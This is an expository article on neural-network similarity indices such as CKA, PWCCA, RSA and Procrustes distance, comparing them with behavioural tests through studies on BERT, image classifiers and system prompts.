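# When a similarity index and a behavioural test disagree about a neural network

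## What a similarity index measures and what a behavioural test measures

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, its activations, to the next. To find out how alike two networks are, researchers can compare their activations with a similarity index, which condenses the comparison into a single number. They can also compare the networks' outputs with a behavioural test, which measures, for example, how many images a network classifies correctly or how often a language model refuses a request. The index depends on how a layer arranges the inputs relative to one another, whether or not later layers use that arrangement. It can therefore disagree with the test, which measures only the outputs for the inputs that somebody tried.

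In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) divide existing measures into representational measures, which compare intermediate activations, and functional measures, which compare outputs. They say that each kind gives a partial view and that we cannot generally expect the two to correlate.

A similarity index always compares two representations. So when an index and a behavioural test conflict "about the same model", the dispute is about whether the model matches another network or an earlier version of itself, or whether two of its layers match each other. A behavioural test can measure a single network, for example by finding that its accuracy is 91%. To compare that result with an index, though, we must first turn it into a comparison too, such as the difference between two accuracies.

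### The representation matrix

We give both networks the same $n$ inputs and pick one layer from each. The representation of the first network's layer, which has $p$ neurons, is an $n \times p$ matrix $X$. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ on input $i$. The second network's layer, which has $q$ neurons, gives an $n \times q$ matrix $Y$ in the same way. The formulas below assume that both matrices are centred, meaning that each column's mean has been subtracted from it.

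The rows of $X$ and $Y$ correspond, because the inputs are the same. The columns do not. Neuron 5 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 5 in the other, and the two layers may not even have the same number of neurons. Outputs are easier in this respect, because the column for "cat" means cat in both networks. (For the same reason the indices are no use on outputs, as Klabunde and colleagues point out: an index unaffected by column order would rate two classifiers as equivalent when each put all its confidence in a different class.)

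Every index therefore has to keep exactly the same value under some changes to a representation, and these changes are called its invariances. The usual candidates are simple transformations: reordering the neurons, rotating the activations, multiplying them all by one factor, shifting them all by a constant, or applying any invertible linear map, which may also stretch some directions and squash others. Choosing an index means deciding which of these transformations should not count as differences.

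### Four indices

**Centred kernel alignment (CKA)** starts from two tables of input-to-input similarities. For each network, take the dot product of every pair of rows, which gives the $n \times n$ tables $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$. An entry is large when the network gives two inputs similar activations. Then write each table out as one long list and compute the cosine of the angle between the lists. With centred matrices this comes to

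$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^{2}}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The value is 1 when the tables match up to an overall factor and 0 when no neuron in one layer correlates with any neuron in the other. This is the linear version; other versions replace the dot product with another measure of similarity between inputs.

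Rotating, reflecting, uniformly scaling or shifting the activations leaves linear CKA unchanged. So does reordering the neurons, which is a special case of rotation and reflection. Linear CKA therefore doesn't depend on which neuron does what or on how strong the activations are overall. Stretching the activations more in some directions than in others does change it.

A similarity index can miss more than the changes to which it is exactly invariant. CKA weights each direction in a representation by its variance and squares those weights. Suppose a layer varies along eleven independent directions, one with variance 10 and ten with variance 1 each, and a second representation keeps only the direction with variance 10. This removes half of the total variance, but CKA between the two is still $100/(\sqrt{110}\cdot 10)$, or about 0.95. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation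 Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found a similar problem in real networks, where CKA can miss the deletion of components that matter for a task.

**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** is older and comes from neuroscience, where Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed it in 2008. It also builds one input-to-input table per system and correlates the two tables. The user chooses one measure to fill the tables and another to compare them. The original version used Pearson correlation for the entries and Spearman's rank correlation for the comparison, so only the order of the entries matters, and applying an increasing function to all the dissimilarities doesn't change the result.

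The first choice also determines what else RSA ignores. Rotations and shifts don't affect a table of Euclidean distances. Scaling doesn't affect a table of Pearson correlations, but rotation generally does. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) lists correlation-based RSA as invariant to rotation, while Klabunde and colleagues list it as not invariant. The algebra favours Klabunde and colleagues, because Pearson correlation subtracts each input's average over the neurons, and a rotation changes that average. RSA with squared Euclidean distances is very close to CKA. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) use an earlier proof to show that the distance counterpart of CKA is proportional to the distance between two such tables, once both are centred by row and column.

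**Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA)** looks for matching directions. It finds one weighted sum of neurons in $X$ and one in $Y$ whose values over the inputs correlate as strongly as possible, and calls that correlation $\rho_1$. It then finds the next-best pair, uncorrelated with the pair before, and so on. The index is a weighted average of these correlations:

$$\mathrm{PWCCA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j \lvert\langle h_i,x_j\rangle\rvert .$$

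Here $x_j$ is the $j$-th column of $X$, and $h_i$ holds the values of the $i$-th direction of $X$ on the inputs. A direction that accounts for more of $X$ gets more weight. A value of 1 means all the weighted directions correlate perfectly.

Since the weights come from $X$ alone, swapping the two representations can change the result, and the two also have different invariances. Uniformly scaling or shifting $X$ has no effect, but rotating it does. Klabunde and colleagues' table also lists PWCCA as not invariant to reordering neurons, which must be a slip, because the formula sums over all neurons and the order of a sum doesn't matter. $Y$ affects the value only through the correlations, so any invertible linear map of $Y$ leaves the value unchanged. A faint signal in $Y$ therefore counts as much as a strong one, provided a weighted sum of neurons recovers it.

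**Orthogonal Procrustes distance** is the most literal of the four. Rotate one representation until it lies as close to the other as it can, and measure what remains:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F=\left(\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*\right)^{1/2},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$, the nuclear norm, is the sum of a matrix's singular values. This is a distance, so 0 means identical up to rotation and a larger value means less alike, the reverse of CKA and PWCCA. On raw activations only rotation and reflection (with reordering) have no effect. Ding and colleagues first centre each representation and divide it by its Frobenius norm, which removes shift and overall scale too, and they then use the squared distance, which lies between 0 and 2. In the example with eleven directions this squared distance is about 0.59. The scales differ, so 0.59 and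 0.95 are not directly comparable, but Procrustes has moved almost a third of the way along its range and CKA about a twentieth.

All these numbers are estimated from a sample of inputs. The usual estimate of CKA tends to be too high when the sample is small, partly because the tables include each input's similarity to itself. Klabunde and colleagues stress using the corrected estimator when a layer has more neurons than the sample has inputs. The corrected estimator still has some bias, and Xiong and colleagues prove that no estimator of CKA or of the squared Procrustes distance is entirely unbiased.

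### How CKA became the usual choice

CKA became prominent mainly through *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019), which adopted it from work on kernel methods and proposed it as a replacement for indices based on canonical correlation analysis. There was a reasonable argument for those older indices. Applying an invertible linear map to a layer's activations and the inverse map to the next layer's weights leaves the network's output unchanged, so a similarity index should not change either.

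Kornblith and colleagues gave two answers. First, any index with that invariance returns the same value for every full-rank representation with at least as many neurons as inputs, and some convolutional networks (the standard design for images) have layers with more neurons than there are training examples. Second, training is sensitive to such maps. Networks that start from different random weights end up with similar directions of largest variance, and an index that ignores scale loses this regularity.

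They supported the argument with a test on ten convolutional networks of the same ten-layer design, trained from different random starting weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer in another ought to be the one in the same position. CKA identified that layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4% and PWCCA 11.1%. Every index did reasonably well on Transformers, the design behind today's language models, so the gap is partly specific to convolutional networks. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for similarity measures, counts CKA among the most commonly used.

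An index does well on this test by finding the same position in the architecture, regardless of behaviour. Ding and colleagues later proposed judging indices by behaviour, so that an index should respond to changes that affect what a network can do, and only to those. Procrustes distance, which the earlier papers had mostly passed over, did consistently well by that standard. Klabunde and colleagues collected the rankings from many such comparisons and found no index that generally stands out.

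### The behavioural tests

The simplest way to compare two networks is to subtract one's accuracy, the share of inputs it gets right, from the other's. This is crude because two networks with equal accuracy may fail on entirely different inputs. Output agreement, the share of inputs on which both networks give the same answer, detects such differences and needs no correct labels. But its range depends on accuracy. Two classifiers that are each 95% accurate can disagree on at most 10% of inputs, so 90% agreement, which sounds high, is the lowest possible.

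A test of accuracy on unfamiliar data uses inputs that differ systematically from the training data. Ding and colleagues included it because networks that differ only in their random starting weights usually give highly correlated answers on familiar inputs but can still diverge on unfamiliar ones. Klabunde and colleagues warn that a match on easy test inputs does not establish a match in general.

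A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on one layer's activations to predict some property, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. It uses the network's internal activations, as a similarity index does, but its result is an accuracy, as with a behavioural task. Ding and colleagues count probe accuracy as behaviour. However, the network never uses the probe, so high accuracy shows that a classifier can extract the information but does not show whether the later layers do. Some similarity indices are also related to probes. According to *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024), several popular indices amount to the average similarity between the outputs of linear readouts, taken over many possible targets.

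Stitching joins the early layers of network A to the late layers of network B through a small layer, which is the only part trained. If the stitched network is about as accurate as B was, then A's representation holds what B's late layers need, in a form the joining layer can convert. Stitching can work in one direction and fail in the other. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) give a simple case in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*. The input of a layer always stitches into its output, because the layer itself does the conversion, but the reverse fails if the layer has discarded information. They found many such asymmetries among 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers, and concluded that a claim of equivalence requires stitching to work in both directions.

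In an intervention, a researcher changes, removes or swaps part of a representation while the network runs, then checks whether the output changes. The simplest example is setting the activations of a group of neurons to zero. Interventions directly test whether the network depends on that part of its representation, which a probe does not. As with stitching, a weakness is that the altered network's later layers may receive activations unlike any they received in training.

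### Four possible outcomes

Put an index and a behavioural test side by side, and there are four combinations.

| | Behaviour the same | Behaviour different |
|---|---|---|
| **Index: same** | Agreement | **Conflict** |
| **Index: different** | **Conflict** | Agreement |

Calling two representations "the same" or "different" based on CKA requires choosing a threshold, because CKA has no built-in cutoff. Two common reference points are the value for untrained networks and the value for networks that differ only in their random starting weights.

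Similarity indices and behavioural tests agree fairly often. Kornblith and colleagues built a network eight times as deep as their standard one and used CKA to find that more than half of its layers closely resembled the last. When they trained a classifier on each layer, accuracy stopped rising less than halfway up, so the extra layers did almost nothing by either measure.

If two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference, as Klabunde and colleagues note. When the index is high anyway, either it is insensitive to the difference or the researcher compared layers that come before it. This can happen despite Almudévar and Ortega's proof that similar representations are sufficient for similar function. In their proof, "similar" means that each representation contains exactly the same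 information about the input, and "function" means what an ideal readout could get from it. A CKA of 0.95 does not guarantee that two representations contain the same information, and a real network's late layers need not be an ideal readout.

The opposite conflict, a low index with matching behaviour, need not involve a mistake. Almudévar and Ortega often found pairs of layers that stitched well but had quite dissimilar representations, because a task requires only the information relevant to it and networks can differ in what else they keep. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove for simple linear networks that two networks can match in function but not in representation, or the reverse. The behaviour may also match only on the inputs tested, in which case the low index was the first sign of a real difference.

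## BERT with most of its components deleted: the index misses a loss that a probe detects

In 2021 Ding and colleagues deliberately damaged a representation in BERT and checked how soon three similarity indices detected the damage. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018, and it is tiny by today's standards. The version they used has twelve layers of 768 neurons each, and the results below are for the last layer.

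The first principal component of a layer's activations is the direction in which they vary most. Each later component is the direction of most variation among those uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and this layer has 768 components. Ding and colleagues deleted them starting with those that had the least variation. As they went, they used each index to measure the distance between the truncated layer and the intact one, and tested how well a linear probe could tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews. The probe was right 80% of the time with the layer intact, compared with 50% for guessing.

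An index measures a nonzero distance long before deleting components does serious damage, so a change counted as detected only once the distance reached a threshold. Each index's threshold was the average distance it gave between BERT networks trained from different random seeds.

| Index | Share of components deleted before detection | Components left (of 768) | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|---|
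| PWCCA | about 55% | about 346 | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | about 115 | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | about 23 | 63% |

By the time CKA passed its threshold, the probe had lost 17 of its 30 points of accuracy above guessing. Just before that point, a researcher comparing CKA with the seed distance would have concluded that the truncation had changed BERT no more than retraining it with a different seed would. But retraining with a different seed has little effect on how accurately a probe reads sentiment.

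### PWCCA reacts too much to the random seed

PWCCA looks like the best of the three indices here, but it has the opposite fault. Ding and colleagues took five pairs of BERT networks that differed only in their seed, and compared each layer of one network with every layer of both. The seventh layers of two such networks should be fairly similar, but the PWCCA distance between them was larger than the distance between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. Changing the seed therefore affected PWCCA more than even large changes in depth did, although depth affects probe accuracy much more than the seed does.

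CKA did better on this test. It placed the other network's seventh layer closer than the fourth or tenth layer of the same network. Procrustes was in between, and could separate layers once they were four or five apart.

### Why the indices react so differently

The indices differ in how much weight they give to a component of a given size. Suppose two representations vary along the same directions and differ only in how much they vary along each. Call these amounts, the singular values, $\lambda_i$ for one representation and $\mu_i$ for the other. The variance along a direction is proportional to the square of its singular value. CKA and the squared Procrustes distance (after normalisation) then reduce to

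$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i^2\mu_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^4}\,\sqrt{\sum_i\mu_i^4}},\qquad d^2=2-\frac{2\sum_i\lambda_i\mu_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i\mu_i^2}}.$$

Deleting the two smaller components of a representation with singular values (10, 1, 1) leaves one with singular values (10, 0, 0). CKA between the two is $10000/(\sqrt{10002}\cdot 100)$, or about 0.9999, and the squared Procrustes distance is $2-200/(10\sqrt{102})$, or about 0.02. The Procrustes distance is therefore about 1% of its range of 0 to 2, while CKA is only about 0.01% below its maximum of 1. Both changes are small, and the deleted components held only 2% of the variance. But if those components carried all the information about sentiment, a sentiment probe's accuracy would fall to chance while CKA stayed at 0.9999.

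CKA weights a deleted component by the fourth power of its singular value, Procrustes by the square, and PWCCA roughly by the singular value itself. If each neuron in the example carries one direction, PWCCA is 10/12, or about 0.83. These weightings fit the order in which the indices passed their thresholds in BERT, with PWCCA first and CKA last.

If we shrink the two small components to a thousandth of their size instead of deleting them, PWCCA returns to exactly 1, because it is unaffected by any invertible linear map of the second representation. CKA and Procrustes barely change. Ding and colleagues suggest that this invariance also leads PWCCA to exaggerate the difference between seeds, because it gives too much weight to unimportant components. A new seed adds noise mainly to these components, whereas the layers of a single network tend to preserve them.

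### How much the experiment shows

The 97% figure depends on how slowly CKA changes as components are deleted and on the threshold, which comes from the CKA distance between two seeds. With a lower threshold, CKA would have detected the change after fewer deletions.

The behavioural test is also limited, because it measures only a probe's accuracy, and BERT itself never classified a sentence. The networks had learned from general text and had no training in sentiment. So the experiment shows that information about sentiment disappeared while CKA stayed high, but not that BERT would have behaved differently, since a network may not use everything a probe can detect.

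Even so, the result matters to anyone who compresses, prunes or edits a network and then uses CKA to check for damage. A value near 1 is good evidence that the largest components have survived, but only weak evidence about anything the smaller ones carry.

### Ranking the indices without a threshold

Ding and colleagues then replaced the threshold with a more general test. They call an index sensitive if it responds to changes that affect behaviour, and specific if it ignores the rest. Their procedure scores both qualities at once:

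1. Collect representations that differ in known ways, for example in seed, depth or number of deleted components.
2. Measure some behaviour $f$ for each one, such as probe accuracy, and take the best-scoring representation $A$ as the reference.
3. For every representation $B$, calculate the gap in behaviour $|f(A)-f(B)|$ and the distance $d(A,B)$ that the index gives.
4. Rank the representations by gap and by distance, and correlate the two rankings.

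A Spearman correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The reference is the best-scoring representation because two low-scoring ones may be bad in different ways, and would then be far apart despite equal scores. Ding and colleagues expected correlations well below 1 on any single test, since an index has to reflect every important difference and $f$ measures only one.

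These are most of their results, as Spearman correlations:

| What varied | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: seed and depth | Probe for question answering | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| BERT: seed and depth | Probe for sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| BERT: seed and deleted components | Probe for sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| BERT: fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
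| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Image classifier: seed and depth | Probe for 100 image classes | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| Image classifier: seed | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.060 | 0.057 | – |

(PWCCA is missing for images because those layers have more neurons than there were inputs. The 0.057 comes from the paper's appendix, as the main table seems to have two numbers in the wrong columns.)

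CKA still comes last when components are deleted, but its score of 0.75 means it does not miss the damage completely. CKA falls as the damage grows and puts the damaged layers in roughly the right order, but retraining the network would have lowered it more. When depth varies, CKA comes first by a small margin. Procrustes is never far behind the leader on the tests where any index does well, which is why Ding and colleagues recommend it as a basis for new indices.

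The row on misleading sentence pairs is the most interesting because it concerns the behaviour of the whole network, without a probe. It covers 100 copies of one pretrained BERT that were fine-tuned, or trained further, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Only the fine-tuning seed differed between copies. The copies do about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy ranges from 0 to nearly 60% on pairs where shared words suggest the wrong answer. Ding and colleagues calculated the indices on ordinary pairs only, and the distances still correlated with the accuracy gaps on the misleading ones. The indices thus gave information that an ordinary accuracy test did not. PWCCA's sensitivity to the seed was therefore not entirely a flaw, since some of it reflected a real difference between networks.

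The choice of layer mattered at least as much as the choice of index. In the seventh layer, CKA's correlation with accuracy on the misleading pairs was 0.66, slightly above PWCCA's 0.65. In the last layer, CKA's correlation was 0.19 and PWCCA's was 0.57.

### The tests that every index failed

The rows with values below 0.25 are Ding and colleagues' challenge set. For language, they trained 100 versions of a smaller BERT, one for each combination of ten pretraining seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds. They measured accuracy on two stress tests, one built around antonyms and the other around numbers. For images, they trained 100 classifiers from different seeds and measured accuracy under 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. The averages for images are close to zero. For images with altered contrast, the Procrustes correlation was −0.23, so networks further from the reference by Procrustes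 distance tended to be closer to it in accuracy.

The paper's introduction says that no index did statistically better than chance on the challenge set, which is a little too strong for the antonym test. Correlations on that test were between 0.2 and 0.35 in most layers, with nominally significant p-values. But many of the 100 networks share a pretraining seed, so they are not independent and the p-values are lower than they should be. On the numerical test, most layers were not significant even before accounting for this dependence.

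Ding and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the failure. Accuracy varied less between these networks than it did on the misleading sentence pairs, so an index had less variation to predict. It may also be harder to account for variation from pretraining and fine-tuning at the same time.

*From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) made some progress on the language half of the set with AD-CKA, an index that combines several layers. It turns each layer's table of input-to-input similarities into the probabilities of a random walk between inputs, multiplies the tables of the chosen layers together, and applies CKA to the products. Its Spearman correlation is 0.41 on antonyms, up from a previous best of 0.24, and 0.20 on numbers, up from 0.12. (The paper's column headings for Spearman and Kendall correlations appear to be swapped, so these figures follow the reading that matches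 the older values.) These are clear improvements, but a correlation of 0.20 is still of little practical use.

AD-CKA also requires a choice of layers, and the best choice depends on the behaviour. For language models, Khandait and Gerken got the best results with layers spread through the network for differences in accuracy, and with the deepest layers for differences in individual outputs. There is no obvious way to choose the layers without already knowing which behaviour has changed.

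### ReSi, a larger benchmark

Ding and colleagues compared a few indices on two kinds of network. *ReSi*, published at the ICLR conference in 2025, covers 24 indices, 14 architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). Nobody knows the true similarity of two representations, and *ReSi* deals with this problem in two ways.

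Two of its six tests use the networks' predictions as the ground truth. Each combination of dataset and architecture has ten networks that differ only in their seed, which gives 45 pairs. An index does well if the pairs it rates as less similar also differ more in accuracy, in one test, or in their individual outputs, in the other.

In the remaining four tests, the correct answer comes from how the networks were made. Three of them compare groups of networks that were trained differently: the groups vary in how many labels were randomised, how reliably artificial shortcuts in the data give away the answer, or how much data augmentation (altered copies of the training examples) was used. Networks from the same group should look more alike than networks from different groups. In the last test, layers close together in a network should look more alike than layers far apart.

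This design does not need a probe, but it assumes that the training had the intended effect on the representations. The benchmark paper reports checking the networks' accuracy for signs of this, but acknowledges that two networks with identical behaviour could still work differently inside, which would distort the scores.

The rankings below combine all six tests, with 1 as the best of 24.

| Index | Language | Images | Graphs |
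|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Procrustes | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| RSA | 5 | 13 | 2 |
| PWCCA | 17 | 16 | 22 |
| Distance correlation | 2 | 2 | 3 |

No index was best on every test, and the rankings of most indices varied widely from test to test. CKA did best on language, although it had done poorly in the deletion experiment, which also used a language model. Jaccard similarity, which researchers seldom use, did best on images. It measures whether inputs have the same nearest neighbours in both representations. Procrustes again ranked in the top half.

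Distance correlation, a relative of CKA that starts from distances between inputs instead of dot products, came second or third in all three fields. The benchmark paper recommends it, along with CKA, for language models, but its steady ranking also makes it a sensible default for someone with no particular behaviour in mind. It is not reliable on every test, since its correlation with accuracy differences between BERT networks was −0.10.

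The BERT results also show that the agreement between an index and a behavioural test can depend heavily on how behaviour is measured. On the film-review task, CKA's correlation with differences in accuracy was −0.06, but for the same networks and the same CKA values, the correlation with differences in predicted probabilities was 0.48. For Procrustes, the correlation rose from −0.14 to 0.40. Networks with equal accuracy can make different mistakes, and the gaps in accuracy between ten near-identical networks are probably mostly noise. Someone who ran only the accuracy test would have blamed CKA and Procrustes for a disagreement that came largely from a crude measure of behaviour. The choice of measure made little difference for PWCCA, which had correlations of −0.33 with differences in accuracy and −0.32 with differences in predicted probabilities.

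### Where an index and behaviour agree

In other settings, an index and a behavioural test give much the same answer. An early example is *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, in which Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) used 1.46 million responses from people who had picked the odd one out of three pictures. For each network, they found the two pictures with the most similar activations and counted the third as the network's choice. They also applied RSA to two other datasets, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen with similar ones close together.

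Both methods showed that how well networks matched people depended on their training data and training objective, while architecture and size made almost no difference. Some agreement between the methods is expected, because each network's "choice" was calculated from the same activations that RSA compares, rather than given by the network as an answer. The networks' accuracy at classifying photographs, their usual task, had almost no relation to how often they agreed with people about the odd one out (a correlation of 0.10).

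Almudévar and Ortega tested their own similarity measure using actual network outputs. They plotted how often stitching two layers preserved more than 95% of the accuracy against the similarity of the layers' representations. The share of successful stitches approached 1 as similarity did. The BERT experiment showed that a CKA close to 1 does not guarantee such success.

The clearest recent case of agreement concerns system prompts, the instructions a developer places before a user's message. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 20 system prompts to 17 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they measured the share of layers in which CKA between the model with and without a system prompt fell below 0.95. They also measured how much wording the model's answers shared across prompts. Models with a larger share of affected layers gave more varied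 answers, with a Spearman correlation of 0.76.

Some of the prompts required a format such as bullet points, which changes the wording of an answer mechanically. Without those prompts the correlation was 0.65. Usama and Chang report a p-value of 0.032 for it, which is what 11 models would give rather than 17, so they may have calculated it on a subset. The 17 models are also not independent, since six belong to the Qwen 2.5 family and all six have few affected layers. Usama and Chang justify the cutoff of 0.95 by saying it is about 300 standard deviations from the values for identical prompts, but by their own figures (a mean of 0.997 and a standard deviation of 0.003) it is about 16. That margin is still ample, and the ranking of the models hardly changes with other cutoffs.

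They then intervened on the models as they answered coding questions under a system prompt, replacing the activations of the five lowest-CKA layers with those from a run without the prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, this changed the output more than doing the same to the five highest-CKA layers. The result supports a link between CKA and behaviour, but the comparison is somewhat lopsided, because replacing activations that the prompt barely changed can hardly have much effect.

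The study also contains a disagreement much like the one in BERT. Prompts that gave the model a persona affected half of the layers on average. Safety prompts, such as an instruction to refuse requests about violence or hacking, affected only 7%, which was statistically no different from the 5% for near-empty prompts. Yet when Usama and Chang trained probes on the 14 smaller models, the probes could tell the categories of prompt apart at every layer with at least 85% accuracy. They conclude that models register safety instructions but do not act on them deeply, and they use this to explain why such instructions are easy to get around.

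The deletion experiment suggests reading Usama and Chang's result more cautiously. They cite earlier work which found that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal, and CKA can easily miss a change confined to one direction of modest variance. Their 100 test questions were general ones about facts, reasoning and writing, so there was little reason to expect a safety prompt to change the answers. Testing whether the prompt has a deep effect would require asking the models for something it tells them to refuse.

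## A few shifted data points: the index reports a difference that behaviour does not show

CKA missed most of the damage to BERT because the deleted components were small. It makes the opposite error when a large change to a representation has no effect on the output. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022; ICLR 2023) proved that shifting some inputs' activations far enough in one direction can bring linear CKA close to zero, even if the next layer doesn't use that direction.

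### How a subset translation works

Davari and colleagues call this change a subset translation. It takes a copy of a representation $X$, adds the same vector $c\,v$ to the rows for some chosen inputs, and leaves the other rows unchanged. The vector $v$ has length 1, and $c$ is the distance each chosen row moves. CKA then compares the copy with the original.

The next layer multiplies these activations by its weights. If $v$ is at right angles to all of that layer's weight vectors, adding $c\,v$ changes none of the results, so the rest of the network computes exactly what it did before. Many directions meet this condition near the output of a classifier. For example, a layer of 500 neurons that feeds ten outputs has at least 490 independent ones.

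CKA falls anyway, because it compares tables of dot products, and the shift adds terms to the copy's table that grow with $c^2$. When $c$ is large enough, the copy's table mostly shows which inputs moved. The original's table has no such pattern unless the moved and unmoved inputs were already far apart.

### The limit formula

As the distance grows, CKA approaches

$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}},\qquad \mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

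Here $\rho$ is the share of inputs that did not move, $m$ is their mean activation (measured from the overall mean), and $\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2$ is the average squared length of an activation vector in the original.

PR is the participation ratio, an estimate of how many dimensions a representation effectively uses, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component. The ratio is 25 if the variance is spread equally over 25 directions, and close to 1 if one direction has nearly all of it.

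When few inputs stay in place, $\rho/(1-\rho)$ is small. When nearly all do, it is large, but $m$ is close to zero because those inputs are almost the whole dataset. The product of the first two factors is the share of the original variance that lies between the means of the moved and unmoved inputs. So CKA stays high only if the split between these groups was already prominent in the original.

The middle factor should be small in practice because the mean of an arbitrary group usually lies close to the overall mean. Davari and colleagues also expect it to be small, but their explanation is that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, keeps activations small. That can't be the reason, since shrinking every activation equally leaves a ratio unchanged.

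Now suppose that only one input out of 10,000 moves. The formula gives the same value if we swap the moved and unmoved groups, because moving one point away from the rest is equivalent, after centring, to moving the rest away from it. We can therefore set $\rho$ to 1/10,000. If the outlier originally had an average squared length and the participation ratio is 25, the limit is

$$\frac{1}{9{,}999}\cdot 1\cdot\sqrt{25}\approx 0.0005.$$

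The other 9,999 points have exactly the same arrangement as before, yet CKA rates the two representations as almost completely unrelated.

How far the points must move is a separate matter. In the same example, if $v$ is a direction in which the layer did not previously vary and the moved inputs are a random selection, CKA falls to about one half at these distances:

| Inputs moved | Distance that halves CKA, in typical activation lengths |
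|---|---|
| 1 of 10,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 5.9 |
| 10% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 1.2 |

A single outlier has to be extreme, but a group of inputs needs only a modest shift.

### Shifts that preserve the boundary between classes

A linear classifier sorts inputs by which side of a flat boundary they fall on. It computes $w\cdot x$, where $w$ is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, and checks whether the result exceeds a threshold. If $v$ is at right angles to $w$, shifting an input by $c\,v$ doesn't change the result, because $w\cdot(x+c\,v)=w\cdot x$. Every input therefore stays on the same side of the boundary and at the same distance from it.

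Davari and colleagues state this as a corollary for the case where all the inputs on one side of the classifier's boundary move together. The same classifier then works on both representations without retraining and with the same margin, which is the gap between the boundary and the nearest inputs. CKA still falls to the limit in the formula. Wide margins are associated with better performance on new data, so the two representations are alike in a way that matters for classification, but CKA does not reflect this similarity.

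### Tests on shifted activations

In the first test, on artificial data, Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from each of two side-by-side, non-overlapping cubes in 1,000 dimensions, then moved one cube in a random direction. No point moved relative to the others in its cube, but CKA soon fell below 0.2. The formula gives a limit of about 0.11 for this arrangement, and CKA should cross 0.2 at a distance of about 11, less than the typical distance of 13 between two points in the same cube.

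Davari and colleagues then examined the last layer before the output in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, using 10,000 training images. A linear classifier could sort these activations into the ten classes with about 91% accuracy. When they moved one class's activations in a direction that crossed none of the classifier's boundaries, CKA dropped quickly to around zero, but a single linear classifier still sorted both the original and the shifted activations with over 90% accuracy. Moving one image's activations also lowered CKA, but only at much greater distances, as the table above suggests.

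Davari and colleagues also found the opposite error, in which CKA is high for layers whose features differ. They compared the early layers of three networks: one trained normally on CIFAR-10, one that had memorised the images with random labels, and one untrained. CKA between the normal network and each of the others was fairly high in these layers, even though their filters (the small patterns that convolutional layers detect) looked very different. The filters are weak evidence against CKA, because it is meant to ignore how a representation is divided among individual neurons, and because even random filters preserve many of the similarities between images. Linear probes trained on the first two layers are better evidence, and they also indicated that the features were not equally useful.

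### Networks trained to have a chosen CKA map

In the tests on shifted activations, Davari and colleagues edited the values by hand after the network had produced them. They also retrained whole networks to change the networks' CKA maps, which are grids showing the CKA between every pair of layers. Researchers often use these maps to compare architectures.

The retraining had two objectives. One was to reproduce the original network's outputs, and the other was to bring the CKA map closer to a chosen target. Whenever accuracy on held-out images fell too far, the procedure reduced the weight on the map, and otherwise it increased that weight. These are the resulting accuracies on test images:

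| Network and version of CKA | Original | First and last layers alike | All layers alike | All layers different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, linear | 85.9% | 85.4% | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| Convolutional, RBF, wider bandwidth | 85.9% | 85.5% | 85.4% | 84.3% |
| Convolutional, RBF, narrower bandwidth | 85.9% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 81.7% |
| Vision transformer | 88.7% | 88.3% | 88.5% | 85.2% |

(RBF versions of CKA replace the dot product with a similarity that fades with distance, and the bandwidth sets how fast it fades.)

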